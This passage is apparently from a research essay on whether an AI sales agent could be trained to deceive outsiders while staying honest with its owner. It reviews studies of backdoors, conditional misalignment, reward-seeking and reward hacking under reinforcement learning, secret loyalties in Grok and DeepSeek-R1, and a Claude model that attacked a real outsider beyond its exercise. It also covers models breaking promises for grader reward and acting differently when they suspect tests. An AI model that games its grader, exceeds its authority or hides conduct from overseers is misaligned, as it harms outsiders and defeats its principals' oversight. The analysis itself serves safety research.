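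Too many contrast examples can weaken a conditional behavior. With only 500 German-influenced lists, raising the number of ordinary lists from 50,000 to 200,000 cut the best result from 16% to at most 2%. Souly and colleagues saw almost no such dilution with their fixed phrases. Clarke and colleagues noticed that the drop came when a batch, the handful of examples behind each update, held fewer than one German-influenced list on average. If the dealer has millions of sales messages and a few dozen honest reports, the reports could be diluted in the same way.

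### Does loyalty itself take many examples?

Kwon, who writes about secret loyalties, argued in February 2026 that the number of examples needed to train a backdoor is a poor guide to the number needed to train loyalty. In a standard backdoor, whoever prepares the data chooses both the trigger and the response. A loyal model is given only the goal of advancing someone's interests. It has to keep track of who that person is and what they want, notice when it could help them, and choose an action that suits the situation. Kwon thinks teaching this probably takes much more data than the 250 documents that taught models to write gibberish.

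A commenter on his post strongly disagreed. The commenter argued that a capable model told to be loyal to a well-known organization could, without further training, draw on what it had already learned about the organization's goals and how loyal agents behave. Pretraining text also contains many examples of people who quietly favor one side, such as advertisers, propagandists and employees with a grudge. Training would only have to connect a cue to a pattern the model has already learned, and the commenter cited the Hitler persona as evidence that this is easy.

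Kwon replied that he had been imprecise. He agreed that the model already has the knowledge, but said the hard part is giving it the disposition to act on that knowledge in situations the training never covered. He added that imitating a famous character on cue is very different from reasoning strategically on someone's behalf. Both thought the question needed an experiment.

*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* gives the commenter's side some further support, because it reports that the Hitler persona doesn't require fine-tuning. The researchers put harmless facts about his life, marked with tags, into the prompt alongside an equal number of untagged facts about an ordinary AI. The model then identified itself as Hitler nearly every time the next question was tagged, and stayed closer to its usual self when it wasn't. Since the weights never changed, the model must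 already have had the character and the ability to switch it on by a cue.

But knowing how a loyal agent behaves is different from behaving like one. Capable models can surely explain that an agent should keep its principal's secrets, yet the roughly 8,000 training examples that Huang and colleagues used reduced the leaks without eliminating them. This supports Kwon, at least for the mundane parts of loyalty. The commenter also conceded that a model's conduct would be less predictable if its principal were obscure, as the dealer is. A model can predict that tractor dealers like profit and dislike unexpected warranties, but not that this one would rather lose a sale than cheat her cousin. She could put facts like that in the agent's instructions, which would take a paragraph and no training examples.

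A model trained to be loyal to one dictator could also come to favor authoritarian governments in general, or become malicious toward everyone, as models have done after training on insecure code. There is little evidence that this happens. Lamerton and Roger found that a trained preference for one named principal was highly specific to that principal, though less so when they left out contrast examples. But favoring someone is much milder than being ruthless on their behalf, and few researchers have looked for these broader effects.

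### The price of the condition and the price of the behavior

Kwon and his commenter are arguing about the price of a behavior, which is a different matter from the price of making it conditional. An agent that schemes for its own benefit also has to notice opportunities, weigh risks and choose suitable actions. If those skills take 50,000 examples to teach, they take 50,000 in a uniformly ruthless agent too. The comparison between the two policies depends on what is left after subtracting them:

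price of the condition = examples for the conditional behavior − examples for the same behavior everywhere

Suppose it takes 5,000 example transcripts to teach an agent to bluff with anyone and 5,200 to teach it to bluff only with buyers. The condition then requires 200 additional examples. Someone who saw only the total might overestimate the number of examples needed for loyalty by a factor of 26.

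Most studies report only how many examples a model needs to learn the conditional behavior, not how many it needs to learn the unconditional version, because researchers who study backdoors have little reason to train a model that misbehaves all the time.

| Behavior | Cue | Examples with the cue | Contrast examples | Same behavior trained without a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Fixed trigger | 250 documents | The rest of the corpus | No |
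| Answers in German (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Fixed phrase | 50 to 90 | About 900 to 100,000 | No |
| Hitler persona | Format of the prompt | 90 | 3,000 | In effect, because the 90 alone produced the persona everywhere |
| 19th-century persona | User's name | 600 | 20,000 | No |
| Misaligned answers after risky financial advice | Standing instruction | 6,000 | None | Yes, with 6,000 examples |

Subtracting one study's count from another's doesn't show how many extra examples a condition needs. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat shifted a model's political views on many subjects with 200 left-leaning or right-leaning answers to dry economics questions, and used no cue. That is more than the 90 examples behind the Hitler persona, but it doesn't follow that adding a condition reduces the number of examples needed. A political leaning and a Hitler persona are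 different things to learn, and the models and settings differed too.

The Hitler experiment gives a fairer estimate of how many extra examples the condition needs. Ninety examples produced the uniform version, and adding 3,000 contrast examples produced the conditional one, so the condition needed at most 3,000 more. The model wrote those itself, so producing them mostly took computing time. The dealer could do something similar by having the original, honest assistant write her reports, but she would still have to think up the situations in which a lie would be profitable.

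The financial advice in the last row gives the best comparison, because Clarke and colleagues trained the same behavior both ways. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky advice, giving some copies ordinary instructions and telling others that they were a malicious, evil assistant. The copies trained with ordinary instructions gave misaligned answers to 54.0% of general questions. The copies trained with the evil instruction did so 53.4% of the time when the test included that instruction and 11.3% of the time when it didn't. The conditional behavior needed no more examples than the uniform one to reach about the same rate, though it still sometimes appeared without the instruction.

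The leakage rose to 24.2% when the training examples used the instruction and fifteen rewordings of it, so a varied cue confines the behavior less well. The dealer's cue also varies, because buyers introduce themselves differently. In runs with a larger step size, the evil instruction didn't confine the misconduct at all without contrast examples.

Adding contrast examples removed most of the misalignment that remained without the evil instruction. After training on 1,500 examples of risky advice under that instruction and 30,000 ordinary questions and answers, 49.4% to 54.2% of answers were misaligned with the instruction present and 3.3% to 5.4% without it. The original model's rate was 4.8%. Replacing the instruction with a meaningless tag worked nearly as well, so the result doesn't depend on telling the model to be evil. The test questions were general, much like the ordinary data, so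 the experiment doesn't show whether the model would give sound financial advice without the cue.

The same experiment also included a version with the ordinary data but no cue, and its result is the hardest to reconcile with the simplicity argument. Training on the 1,500 risky examples alone made 19.0% to 25.0% of answers misaligned. Mixing in the 30,000 ordinary examples reduced that to between 3.4% and 6.4%. When most of the data show good behavior, the uniform policy fits badly and training nearly eliminates it, while the conditional policy survives. A company that adds some ruthless transcripts to a large collection of helpful conversations may therefore find the conditional agent easier to produce.

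Sometimes a condition takes no extra work to train because the model learns it by accident. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* points out that a fixed instruction or repeated phrase in the training data can make a model learn a behavior conditionally when the researchers wanted it to be general. This fits Saxena's results with tags, but it helps the dealer only if the model happens to learn the condition she wants.

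The number of examples needed also depends on the training method. Clarke and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with 5,000 examples, 8% of them for Michael, using two versions of gradient descent. Under the plain version, Qwen3-8B gave old-fashioned answers 8.8% of the time to Michael and 10.1% of the time to everyone else. Under AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight and is standard for language models, the rates were between 16.0% and 80.5% for Michael and at most 5.0% for everyone else. AdamW therefore produced a conditional habit from the same data that gave only a weak, uniform one under plain gradient descent, though the plain version may have just needed more training.

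A model can also learn the condition and later lose it. When Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights on the number lists, rather than a small set of added weights, all nine runs learned to answer Michael in German. Six of them later stopped completely, although the training data had not changed. None of the nine runs with added weights stopped, but they used a larger step size, so the difference may not be due to which weights were trained. A dealer who tested her agent halfway through training could have seen it distinguish perfectly between its principal and outsiders, then shipped a version that no longer did.

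Learning a condition as simple as a tag or a name, then, seems to take between zero and a few thousand extra examples, which a model can write for itself. No study has measured the number for "the person I work for". The counts also don't account for the dealer's model already being honest with the people it serves, so training may need to preserve that loyalty more than teach it.

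## Evidence from reinforcement learning and varied training

Most of the experiments so far taught models by example. Companies also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and gradient descent makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This method would suit the dealer, who can score a sales pitch by what the tractor sold for but would struggle to write a perfect pitch for the model to copy.

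A common version, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the agent writes four replies to one buyer. Three are honest and earn $100 each. The fourth invents a rival bid, offers a two-year warranty and earns $500. The average is $200 and the standard deviation is about $173, so each honest reply has an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth has +1.73. Training then makes everything in the fourth reply more likely, including the warranty, which the dealer never authorized. With imitation, the dealer would have chosen the replies that the agent copied.

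### Traits that rise with reward

Evolutionary biologists describe a similar process with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the equation states that the average level of a trait changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, with reward in place of reproductive success. In a small simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that correlated with quality became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that none of the attempts displayed could not change.

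Disloyalty could therefore spread without anyone meaning to reward it. If unauthorized promises close more sales, and the dealer scores the agent before the repair bills arrive, training will teach the agent to exceed its authority. But training can't reinforce hiding mistakes from the dealer if the agent never tries it.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates how fast such changes happen. It uses a replicator-type equation, also from population genetics, which in its simplest form is

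log-odds after a batch = log-odds before + κη × g

where g is the behavior's advantage in standard deviations of reward and κη is a constant of the training recipe. The researchers fitted the constant on one training run and used it to predict how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. With measurements taken only before reinforcement learning, the same method predicted whether a given misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

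The equation implies that a rare behavior can become common fairly quickly if it increases reward. With g = 1 and an invented constant of 0.02, a behavior that starts in 1% of attempts appears in half of them after about 230 batches. One that starts in a millionth of attempts takes about 690 batches, only three times as long. But training can only reinforce a behavior that occurs, and a run may be too short to sample one that happens once in a million attempts.

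### What works in every environment

AI companies train one model on many kinds of task, called environments, and a behavior rewarded in all of them has more chances to be reinforced than one rewarded in only a few. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that.

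Invented numbers show why variety could matter so much. Suppose a training run multiplies a behavior's relative frequency by about 22,000 (e^10) if the behavior is rewarded in every batch. Each environment has its own narrow trick, which starts out 100 times as common as a general strategy that gets the same reward in every environment. With one environment, both grow equally and the trick stays 100 times as common. If the same run is split between two environments, each trick is rewarded in only half the batches and grows 148-fold, so the general strategy ends up about 1.5 times as common as each trick. With ten environments, it ends up 81 times as common.

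*Physics of RL* reports a similar tradeoff in a more careful toy model. Enough variety in training could make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, however unlikely it was at the start. On a log-log plot of initial likelihood against training variety, a roughly straight line separated the cases where this reasoning became dominant from those where it did not.

None of these works discusses an agent that is ruthless to outsiders and loyal to its principal, so applying them to the dealer is an inference. Suppose she trains her agent in two environments. In one, it haggles with buyers, and she scores it on profit. In the other, it writes reports, and she scores them against a full record of what it promised. An agent with a fixed habit of deceiving everyone does well in the first and badly in the second. The ruthless-but-loyal agent does well in both, and so does a reward-seeker.

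| Policy | Haggling, scored on profit | Reports, scored against the records | Reports, scored on how pleased the dealer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of deceiving everyone | High | Low | High |
| Ruthless-but-loyal | High | High | Low |
| Reward-seeking | High | High | High |
| Honest to everyone | Low | High | Low |

The replicator equation gives a rough estimate of how long a loyal policy would take to overtake one that deceives everyone. The two policies do equally well when the agent haggles. If honesty beats lying by one standard deviation when the agent reports to its principal, the loyal policy's average advantage, in standard deviations, equals the share of training tasks that are reports. Suppose the loyal policy starts out 1,000 times rarer. With the same constant of 0.02, it becomes as common as the other after about 690 batches if half the tasks are reports, and after about 3,450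 if a tenth are. The number of batches therefore depends heavily on how often the agent reports to its principal, but only logarithmically on the initial preference for uniform ruthlessness. The estimate is rough because real advantages change during training and the equation treats the policies as separate, although they share the same weights.

If this is right, reinforcement learning on a suitable mix of tasks makes it hard for an AI to remain ruthless to everyone in a crude way. It does much less against a calculating form of uniform ruthlessness. A calculating agent understands that lying to the dealer gains it nothing while she grades its reports against the records, so it will report honestly for as long as the grading lasts.

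The dealer can't fix this with more contrast examples of the same kind, because a loyal agent and a reward-seeker both report honestly when the grading is accurate. When the grader mistakenly rewards a pleasing lie, training favors the reward-seeker. It favors the loyal agent only when the reward-seeker misjudges what the grader wants, which a more capable model should do less often. Stating loyalty as a single rule doesn't help either, since "get a high score" is just as short.

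### Loyal to the principal or to the grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behavior changed to match. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that described what the grader scored highly. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model could not simply copy behavior from them.

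Changing one belief turned out to be insufficient. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore gave one copy of the model documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the user or developer wanted the opposite, and gave a second copy the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of the behavior when the grader wants it − rate when the other party wants it

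A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The method was tested on three models, each trained to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on harmless questions of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations. Their preferences between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so training did not just make the model more obedient to everyone.

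In the test most relevant to the dealer, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
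|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A supervisor is a kind of principal, so whether the late version kept its promises to its principal depended mainly on what it thought would score well. It often stated this in its written reasoning. It already broke its promises at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, and learning that the grader valued honesty stopped it. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

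If the dealer only rewards loyalty, she may get an agent whose real principal is the grader. This makes little difference while she does the grading and knows the facts, but it starts to matter when she grades carelessly, stops grading or hands the job to someone else. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that models with motives of this kind will try to perform well only in ways that someone can check, and the dealer can't check for the unauthorized warranty until a buyer's gearbox fails. The essay also warns that such motives can change after deployment, for example through context that copies of a model share, so a good record in the first month is limited reassurance.

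A reward-seeker could also be disloyal in a less obvious way. In one example highlighted by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. If a buyer's message included a similar note saying that the grader rewards low prices, a reward-seeker might sell the buyer a tractor at a very low price.

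The o3 results may not apply directly to the dealer's model, which has been through safety training that the o3 versions had not. The documents also did not change what the models recalled in some of the environments, and models sometimes identified a conflict between grader and user as a test. One chose the user's preference because it predicted that graders would reward that choice.

The LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same trend. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though the difference could be due to the amount of training, the mix of tasks or the model itself.

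Reward-seeking may also be limited to some situations. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A model might reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training environments, but in a chat follow its ordinary habits of pleasing the user. If the dealer uses reinforcement learning only to train her agent to haggle, it might still write its Friday report honestly out of habit.

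She could adapt the test to her own agent. One copy would learn from invented documents that the grader likes cheerful reports while the dealer wants to hear about every mistake, and a second copy would learn the reverse. If both copies told her about the warranty, she would have some evidence that the agent was being candid for her sake. But passing this one test would not rule out every motive other than loyalty. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

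### When cheating the grader spreads

Reward hacking is getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend, such as making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. It differs from reward-seeking because a model can do it from habit, without reasoning about a grader, but the two can reinforce each other. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its average grader gap on a question of coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which had learned to hack less thoroughly.

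In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, reported that reward hacking can lead to broad misalignment. As Højmark and colleagues summarize the finding, training on overt reward hacking led to more misaligned behavior on prompts unlike the training tasks. They attribute this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly.

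The model discovers this misconduct by itself during reinforcement learning, but as with insecure code and bad medical advice, the victim is someone it is meant to serve, here the developer who set the task. So although the result seems to support the claim that ruthlessness spreads, it shows disloyalty spreading to other misconduct, not harm to outsiders turning into disloyalty. Her agent would be in the same position as the reward hackers only if it found ways to inflate its recorded profit, for instance by booking sales that later fall through.

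According to *Conditional misalignment*, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of its answers supply the reward. They found that some misalignment remained in particular contexts, and called this context-dependent misalignment. Supervised fine-tuning leaves a similar conditional misalignment, so the effect isn't limited to training by imitation.

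The result shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model that behaves differently in different settings, which the dealer's plan requires. But nobody chose the settings in which the model behaved well, so its good conduct may not extend to the ones she cares about.

Telling the model during training that the hack is allowed reduces the spread, and Anthropic has used this method for its production models. Højmark and colleagues explain that the method narrows the gap between what the developer intends and what the grader rewards. On this account, profitable lies that the dealer orders should damage the agent's loyalty less than profitable shortcuts she would have forbidden.

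### Good traits spread too

If traits spread because a model has general tendencies, they should also spread when the training is benign. OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested this with realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as law and education. The conversations were written to call for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and the paper compared that model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

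The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did statistically significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. In a stricter test, the 5% came only from conversations about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

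A third model, trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions, showed no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, so the reward caused the improvement. The dealer therefore has to reward her agent for being candid with her, and should not expect candor as a side effect of rewarding only usefulness.

These results support the premise behind the simplicity argument, that training in one setting can shift a trait everywhere, but they don't show that there is only one trait. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared evaluation scores across OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, and found an average correlation of only about 0.11 between two evaluations. A single underlying factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, which is more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance but leaves most of the variation unexplained. An agent could plausibly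 become more honest toward its principal without improving in everything else.

The spread of good traits would also have a drawback for the dealer. If rewarding honest reports makes the agent more honest in general, it may start telling buyers about cracked gearboxes. The rewards for haggling would discourage this, and under the replicator equation, the policy of being honest with the dealer and deceiving buyers should eventually win, since it earns more than being honest with everyone or deceiving everyone. But OpenAI's traits deliberately included fairness and concern for people other than the user, and nobody has yet measured what happens when loyalty is the only good trait rewarded.

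An agent that starts with well-established good traits may also resist her plans. Before asking health questions, the researchers told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The ordinary model's average score fell by 0.251, compared with 0.119 for the model with beneficial training. Both responded about equally to instructions to be a careful adviser, so the beneficial training had not made the model ignore instructions in general.

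Fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave a result more favorable to the dealer. The researchers compared the model given beneficial training with a version from before any of this reinforcement learning.

| Change in score after training on bad medical advice | Before reinforcement learning | After beneficial reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (quality of health answers) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
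| General misalignment test | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse health advice, by nearly the same amount on HealthBench, but the harm spread much less to other subjects in the model with beneficial training. If the same protection applies when a model is trained to deceive buyers, a company's thorough alignment training would make its model easier to turn into a ruthless but loyal agent, at least by fine-tuning. However, the comparison can't show that beneficial traits were responsible, because the other model had not been through this reinforcement learning. A long run of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's existing habits, good or bad, harder to change.

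## Deployed models that treat people differently, or fail to

Researchers chose the training in the experiments so far, but with released models, people notice the behavior first and have to guess what training caused it. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 concern models that treated someone differently because of who that person was, or failed to when they should have. In each case, the training data are unknown, and nobody outside the company has a version of the model without the suspected training for comparison. These cases can therefore show that identity-dependent conduct arises in practice, but not how hard it is to learn.

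### Grok and its owner

In July 2025, the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. According to Gizmodo, Grok displayed a caption about considering Musk's views, consulted 29 of his posts and 35 web pages, and answered "Israel". Howard wrote that less sensitive topics did not set off the same search.

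Willison (2025) reports in *Grok*, a post on his software blog, that he got the same behavior on his first attempt. Grok's visible reasoning cited Musk's influence as the reason for checking his stance. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a blunter line from another user's session, in which Grok considered "alignment with Elon Musk's view" because xAI had built Grok.

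Grok did not always search for Musk's views. For one user, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides' arguments. So Grok's conduct did depend on Musk's identity, but mainly when a user asked for its own opinion. Musk was not in the conversation, and the paying customer who was had not asked what he thought.

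Willison found no instruction from xAI that would explain this. When he asked Grok to repeat its system prompt, the text it gave him did not mention Musk and told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. His best guess was that Grok was reasoning from the facts that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. Four days later, xAI gave much the same account, saying that Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

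If this account is right, Grok combined facts it already had with a general tendency to speak for its maker, so the deference may have needed no training examples of its own. This fits the view of Kwon's commenter, who thought a capable model could infer most of what loyalty involves from what it had already learned.

But xAI's account does not explain where the inclination came from. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that advancing the chief executive's interests is a simple goal for a model that knows who made it, and that loyalty to creators is also common among the characters in its training text. The essay also suggests that siding with Musk may have been a good proxy for whatever xAI's training rewarded. If graders tended to prefer answers close to his views, for example, training would have taught the deference without anyone planning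 it, though only xAI could check whether this happened.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a deployed model, apparently Grok, that "systematically" consulted one person's views. "Systematically" is too strong for a handful of trials with mixed results. The loyalty was also poorly hidden, since anyone who expanded the reasoning could read the searches. Grok may not be the only model to show mild favoritism of this sort. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems downplay their creators' controversies. Looking up the owner's opinion is much milder than deceiving people on his behalf, though, and nobody tested whether Grok would do that.

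### DeepSeek-R1 and disfavored groups

The second case involves actual harm, at least in the form of bad work. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security firm CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks, with a system prompt that described whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan or an organization run by Uyghurs. The client had no bearing on what the code needed to do. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the description, one of which named no client. Another language model rated how secure the code was. On 85 answers that a person also rated, its verdicts on whether the code was vulnerable were 91% accurate.

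R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when no client was named and 27.2% of the time when the client was an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, referring to the relative increase, which is 43%. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points.

Each description of the client received only 250 answers. By a rough calculation that treats those answers as independent, luck alone would produce a rise this large in one or two of the 120 comparisons. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss as luck, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code with mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), all subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive.

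In a follow-up test, R1 had to build a complete web app for a Uyghur community. Every attempt had severe flaws. One app had working sign-up and administration pages but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could read the users' data. In 35% of the attempts, R1 failed to store passwords safely. A request for a football fan club's website produced less serious flaws. The Uyghur prompt contained several sensitive terms, so we can't tell from this test which of them mattered.

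R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 wrote in its reasoning that the group was sensitive but that it would help anyway, laid out a detailed plan, and then refused in its answer. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add, so the refusals came from the weights.

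R1's conduct therefore seems to have depended on identity, but the victim was the client the code was meant for. In the terms used for the dealer, R1 served some principals worse than others because of the group they belonged to. A model might do this because it secretly works for the Chinese government, or merely because a tense political topic distracts it from writing code. Counting security flaws can't show which explanation is right.

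CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It suggests that DeepSeek may have added training to comply with Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". This training may have taught R1 to associate names like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and the association may then have affected its code. CrowdStrike regards this as a possible instance of emergent misalignment, and thinks it unlikely that anyone trained R1 to write insecure code.

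That would be encouraging for the dealer, who wants an agent whose ruthlessness carries over to new situations but not to her. Something similar would have happened here without anyone planning it, because the harm would have spread from one kind of task to another while remaining tied to the same people.

Other work gives the explanation mixed support. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers with those of several other models, most of them developed in the West. R1's answers differed significantly from the others' on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions about sensitive subjects in American politics, so the slant was specific to China. However, the version of R1 hosted by AWS, Amazon's cloud service, did not show the slant. If AWS was running the same weights, something other than the weights must have produced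 at least part of it.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests the opposite. It identifies internal features for alignment with the Chinese government in DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and measures how they affect answers to 30 neutral questions on subjects like Tiananmen and Tibet. Turning down R1's feature while the model writes code for a Tibetan client would test CrowdStrike's suggestion fairly directly. If the code became as secure as usual, the political disposition would be the likely cause of the security flaws.

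The closest thing to a comparison model is a smaller version of R1, made by training a Llama model on answers from the full R1. CrowdStrike found the same biases in it, often more extreme. If the original Llama lacks them, they must have come from R1's answers. That still wouldn't show what gave R1 the biases, or how much training it took.

### A Claude model and a stranger

The remaining case is a model that should have treated people differently but didn't. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model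 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it tried to attack the maintainer of a software project unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described its target as a persona, as if the maintainer were a character invented for the exercise. This suggests an innocent explanation, that the model spares real strangers but mistook this one for a fictional character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access. The model resumed from a summary of its earlier work, to which the researchers added up to 16 clarifications. These indicated in various ways that the maintainer was a real person, had no connection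 to the exercise and was not a permitted target.

The attacks did not become rarer as the clarifications accumulated, though they should have if mistaken identity were the cause. With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. With that many runs, the true rate could be as low as about 89% at the usual 95% confidence level.

After about four clarifications, the model answered more often than not, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked when it resumed the task. So asking the agent "Who am I?" would be a poor way for the dealer to test its loyalty.

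A direct order prevented attacks much better than facts about the victim did. When the summary also included a section telling the model to leave the maintainers alone, it attacked in three of 25 runs. This looks a little like a model that cares nothing for outsiders but usually obeys its principal. But loyalty also requires staying within one's authority, and Mythos 5 had already exceeded its authority before anyone gave that order, much like the dealer's agent who promises a warranty to close a sale. The model also never had a reason in the test to harm AISI, the party it was working for. The results, like training data that contain only buyers, therefore fit both a model that would harm anyone and one that would harm only outsiders.

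Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence with a bias toward the conclusion that would let it continue the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file in the project for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments favored simulation, and they became more frequent as the attack went on. The researchers suggest that training may have favored reasoning that lets the model finish a task, whether or not the reasoning is true. This is related to reward-seeking, but the model need not be thinking about a grader. They also suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They had no access to training details,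 and there is no sign that anyone trained the model to disregard who its victims were.

To see whether the problem was more widespread, they ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to attack someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
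| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but mostly because it expected to fail, so its clean record is little evidence of how it regards outsiders. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was correct, since the runs were simulated.

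The low rates for the newer Claude models may reflect real progress. But these models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and the researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from better values or from better detection of tests. If it came from detection, the models have learned to make their behavior depend on who is watching, and a dealer who tests her agent before using it would see only how it behaves when observed.
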